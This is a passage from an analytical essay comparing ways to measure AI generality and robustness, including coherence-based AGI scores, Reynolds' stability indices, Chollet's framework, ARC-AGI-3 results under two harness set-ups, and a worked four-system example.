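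GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure and GPT-4 about 7%. (The scores in the table above give about 22% for GPT-5. The inputs may differ, since the paper puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58% instead of 57%.) Most of GPT-5's loss comes from its zero for memory storage. If any score is zero, M(*p*) is zero for every *p* from −1 to 0, so half of the range contributes nothing. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get only about 36%, although its AGI score would be 90%.

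The measure is therefore very sensitive to whether a tester scores an ability at zero or just above it. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 1%, its AGI score would rise by a tenth of a point, but the new measure would rise from about 22% to 36%. The paper simulates a rise in memory storage to 30%, which by the same calculation would bring the new measure to about 54%. Testers who assess a model by hand can easily differ by one percentage point on an ability, so a penalty this steep near zero makes the result unreliable for models like GPT-5.

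*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also calls a model resilient if its score stays high as the averaging becomes stricter. But this changes only how the model's ten scores are averaged. A model with ten perfect scores would get a perfect result however strict the averaging, and could still lose half its accuracy when someone rewords the questions.

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed another approach, which measures generality separately from capability. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot how often an agent succeeds at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the agent succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and fails at nearly all harder ones.

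Suppose tasks have ten levels of difficulty. One agent solves every task up to level 5 and none above, while another solves half the tasks at every level. They are equally capable, but the first is far more general, because the second fails many easy tasks while solving some of the hardest. By this definition, a system can be general without being very capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found highly capable agents that were very specialized.

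A sudden drop in performance counts in an agent's favour on this measure but against it in a robustness test, because the horizontal axes differ. Any agent must fail once tasks become hard enough, and a sudden drop at that point means that it didn't fail on easier tasks. Misspelled words and irrelevant sentences should barely make a task harder, so a sudden drop when they are added is a fault. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agent being tested, which the experiments with edited competition problems lacked.

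### Whether the profile persists

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the AGI score relies on a single test session. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, but the score would record only the 70%. Reynolds compares general intelligence to a biological species, whose members share many traits because mechanisms such as reproduction keep those traits together. On this view, an intelligent system needs both a set of abilities and something that keeps them working when conditions change.

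A second objection is that equal weights treat all abilities as equally important. Reynolds doubts that a system with no long-term memory storage could be generally intelligent, yet scoring zero on that ability lowers the total by only ten points. The illustrative weights that Reynolds suggests instead make this problem worse. They give reasoning 14%, knowledge 13% and memory storage 7%, so GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. The weights depend mostly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Nearly everyone can store memories to some extent, so we can learn little from such data about a system that can't do it at all.

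To answer the first objection, Reynolds proposes retesting all ten abilities under three kinds of perturbation. The first is a delay of one to seven days, with nothing carried over from the earlier session. The second removes aids, such as a search tool or most of the model's context window. The third changes the questions by rewording them, adding noise or moving a skill to another subject. Testers announce the three kinds in advance but choose the particular perturbations at random and publish the random seeds only afterwards, so that developers can't prepare for them.

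The *profile stability index* then measures whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives. For one perturbation, it is

(1 + *r*) / 2

where *r* is the correlation between the ten scores before and after. An index of 1 means that the pattern is unchanged, and 0 means that it has reversed.

If a perturbation halves every score, the correlation is still exactly 1, so the index indicates perfect stability although the model has lost half its ability. Reynolds points this out and requires a second number beside the index, the average score after the perturbation divided by the average before, capped at 1. In this case it is 0.5.

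The two numbers together can still fail to show the loss of a single ability. Reynolds describes a model that scores 80% on retrieval while the facts are in view and 20% once they are gone, and, separately, a profile with scores from 45 for memory storage to 90 for speed. The table combines the two by setting retrieval in that profile to 80. The last row describes a different system, with four abilities at 91, four at 89 and two at 90. A rewording makes two of the abilities at 91 swap scores with two at 89.

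| What the perturbation does | Profile stability index | Ratio of averages | Abilities that lose more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Cuts retrieval from 80 to 20 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Moves four scores by 2 points | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The model that loses three quarters of its retrieval score looks fairly stable on both numbers. Its index is above 0.7, the level Reynolds expects of a system whose aids merely extend an ability it already has. The evenly capable system loses almost nothing but has the worst index of the three, because small changes in its scores completely rearrange a nearly flat profile. An index of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0, so the pattern is already random at that point, although Reynolds describes it as halfway to random.

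The last column counts large losses separately for each ability, as the robustness axiom does, and describes all three cases correctly. It works for flat profiles and requires no separate correction for a general decline.

Averaging over several perturbations can also let one harmless perturbation hide a very damaging one, because Reynolds first transforms each correlation with a function that grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. If one perturbation hardly affects a model (a correlation of 0.999) and another scrambles its profile completely (a correlation of 0), the combined index is still 0.98.

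Reynolds adds two indices. The *durable learning index* is the share of newly taught material that a system retains after one, three and seven days. The *error-decay index* measures how much a system improves over five attempts with feedback, with a penalty for getting worse along the way. If its error rates are 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%, it has removed 75% of its errors, but the rise from 50% to 60% makes up an eighth of the total change, so the index is 0.75 × 7/8, or about 0.66.

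The combined stability score is the cube root of the product of the three indices. It omits the ratio of averages, which Reynolds added to catch a general decline. A model whose scores all halve could have a profile index of 1, and with 0.9 on each of the other two, its combined score would be 0.93. That is above the 0.9 that Reynolds suggests, as an illustration, for a system to count as general-purpose. Reynolds also recommends scoring models with few or no aids, which would expose some of these losses but not those caused by rewording. The paper only proposes these indices, and all its figures are invented, so it isn't evidence about how stable any real model is.

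### Known variation and unfamiliar tasks

A tester who writes down an admissible family decides in advance what kinds of change to expect. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls the ability to cope with expected variation robustness, and argues that it is only the lowest degree of generalization. A program that recognizes cats in new photographs after training on many others has it. The next degree, flexibility, is the ability to handle a broad category of tasks, including situations the program's developers didn't foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have this ability. The highest degree is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

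Chollet also distinguished situations that are new to a system from those that are new to its developers as well. A chess program may meet a position it has never seen, but its developers knew the rules of chess and built that knowledge in. A test of the program's own ability to generalize should use tasks that are new to both the program and its developers. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

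Robustness tests and tests of adaptation therefore can't substitute for each other. A model could be robust to every rewording of school maths problems and still be unable to learn a simple game, or it might learn new games quickly but make mistakes when someone replaces the name Anna with Omar in a maths problem.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of tests based on this idea. In the first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few example puzzles with coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games instead. The player sees a board and a few controls but no instructions, and has to find out by experimenting how things move, what the goal is and how to reach it.

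ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how many actions they take as well as on whether they solve the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This standard is stricter than a typical person's performance because it leaves out the people who failed. A model that tries every possible action may finish a level eventually, but it will score badly.

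ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that every person can solve every game. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the previous version, and at least two solved it.

The foundation hides the games used for official scores from the public. It calls them "semi-private" because it has to send them to the companies that run the models, and it requires those companies not to keep the data. *ARC Prize 2025* warns of a subtler problem, in which a model does well on hidden puzzles because its training covered so many similar public ones. The model is then solving new puzzles of a familiar type, so a high score is evidence of something closer to what Chollet called robustness than to flexibility.

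### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

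From September, the foundation reported two scores for some models, one for each of two *set-ups*. A set-up, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the games. The *standard* set-up is minimal and the same for all companies, and it lets a model write notes and carry them from one move to the next. The *adapted* set-up uses features that the model's company designed. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history to make it fit.

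| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That table doesn't label the set-up, but its figures match the adapted scores wherever the foundation or the press has published both. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for the same three models, from results the foundation released on 4 December. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, had earlier given 79% for Fable 5.2. The foundation runs each test only once, so a difference of two points may not mean anything.

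Some comparisons in the press mixed the two set-ups. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard set-up. When both models use the standard set-up, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two models released less than two months apart.

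In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. It also said at launch, and again in September, that a perfect score would not prove a system to be AGI. Unlike most situations outside a game, each game has fixed rules, no element of chance, and a definite goal.

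### The same model in two set-ups

GPT-6.2 Astra's score differs by nearly 30 points between the set-ups. If the change of set-up is an admissible perturbation, the model isn't robust. But if the change produces a different system, the difference in scores isn't a drop in either system's performance.

The robustness axiom changes only the task and keeps the agent the same. Switching set-ups changes what the agent remembers, but not the games, controls or scoring. If "agent" means a model together with its controlling program, as in the tests with faulty tools, the two set-ups involve different agents. By contrast, changing a tool's formats left the agent the same, so a loss there did count against its robustness.

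If a claim is about the model alone, however, the set-up is one of the conditions in which the model has to work, and someone could reasonably require it to work in several. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. In its view, the standard set-up shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the other set-up shows how well a model does with features designed for it.

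GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that what the standard set-up mostly adds is a test of note-taking. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the adapted set-up, even the version with no extra reasoning solved nearly everything, so the games were not too hard for the model. In the standard set-up, the model's hidden reasoning disappears after each move, so it loses anything it worked out but didn't write down. The Decoder gives the same reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which rose to 38.3% when OpenAI ran the model with its reasoning retained. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, but a different one from discovering the rules of a game.

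Neither set-up matches the conditions for people. Models can keep notes in both, whereas the human players had no scratch pad. The adapted set-up is closer on the point that matters most for these scores, because only there does a model retain its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, as the human players did.

Reynolds would treat the change as the removal of an aid. The proposed test counts a loss of less than 20 points at each step as graceful and a loss of more than 30 as a sign that the aid was making up for a missing ability. Fable 5.2 degrades gracefully, with a loss of about 16 points, and Gemini 4 Argon does not, with a loss of about 48. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 29.7, just under the 30-point threshold. But hidden reasoning is part of how these models think, so deleting it is more like making a person forget the last minute than taking away their notebook. People would also do badly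 after that, and few would conclude that they had lacked the ability.

The case for calling it a different system is therefore stronger, provided that the added software contains no knowledge of the test. According to The Decoder, Chollet similarly distinguishes software built for one benchmark from general settings that any customer can use. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with the official 30.16%. If developers design such a harness after studying the public games, some of their understanding may end up in the software. Chollet's definition was meant to exclude this situation, in which the games are new to the model but not to the harness's developers.

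An admissible perturbation of ARC-AGI-3 would have to change the games. A tester could recolour the objects, turn the board on its side or swap the controls without changing the solution much. A model that had worked out the rules by experiment should do about as well as before, while one that relied on resemblance to earlier games might do worse. The published scores don't compare original and altered games, so even a score of 100% doesn't show that a model would do about as well on the altered ones.

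The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 but much less on a private set of puzzles based on the video game *The Witness*. When those puzzles combined familiar rules in less familiar ways, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The newest models may not have this weakness, but we can't rule it out from their ARC-AGI-3 scores alone.

### Four systems on both kinds of test

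A hypothetical test has 1,000 questions, 100 on each of ten subjects. A *broad* system answers 90 questions correctly in every subject, while a *narrow* one answers 90 correctly in each of two subjects and none in the other eight. After a rewording that preserves the correct answers, a *robust* system loses one in 45 of its correct answers, and a *fragile* one loses a third. Each system always gives the same answer to the same question, and none gets a question right after the rewording that it got wrong before.

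| System | Score before | Score after | Questions lost, out of all 1,000 | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and robust | 90% | 88% | 2% | 98% |
| Broad and fragile | 90% | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Narrow and robust | 18% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Narrow and fragile | 18% | 12% | 6% | 67% |

A breadth score like the AGI score is 90% for both broad systems, and the share of correct answers kept when tasks are perturbed is 98% for both robust systems, so both measures are needed to identify the system that is broad and robust.

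With a failure share of 5%, the two robust systems pass the robustness axiom and the two fragile ones fail, but the narrow and fragile system barely fails. If it knew one subject instead of two, it would lose 3% of all questions and pass. A tester can avoid this by counting losses only among the questions that a system could answer before the rewording. Both fragile systems then lose 33% of those questions, however many subjects they know.

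ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new, which neither result covers. Two narrow and robust systems might have identical rows in this table even though only one of them could learn a third subject from a few examples.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has proposed that generality means not acting stupidly in new settings. This definition covers both breadth and robustness, since an unfamiliar subject and a familiar question in new words are both new settings. It also emphasizes a system's worst mistakes over its average performance. The broad but fragile system fails this standard because it can answer some questions correctly but gets them wrong when they are reworded.

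Whether the narrow and robust system meets Armstrong's standard depends on what it does outside its two subjects. It gets the same 18% whether it invents answers to questions about law or replies that it doesn't know any law, but only inventing answers counts as acting stupidly. A system that declined every question would never act stupidly, just as an agent that always scores zero satisfies the robustness axiom. Armstrong's standard therefore also needs to require a minimum level of capability.
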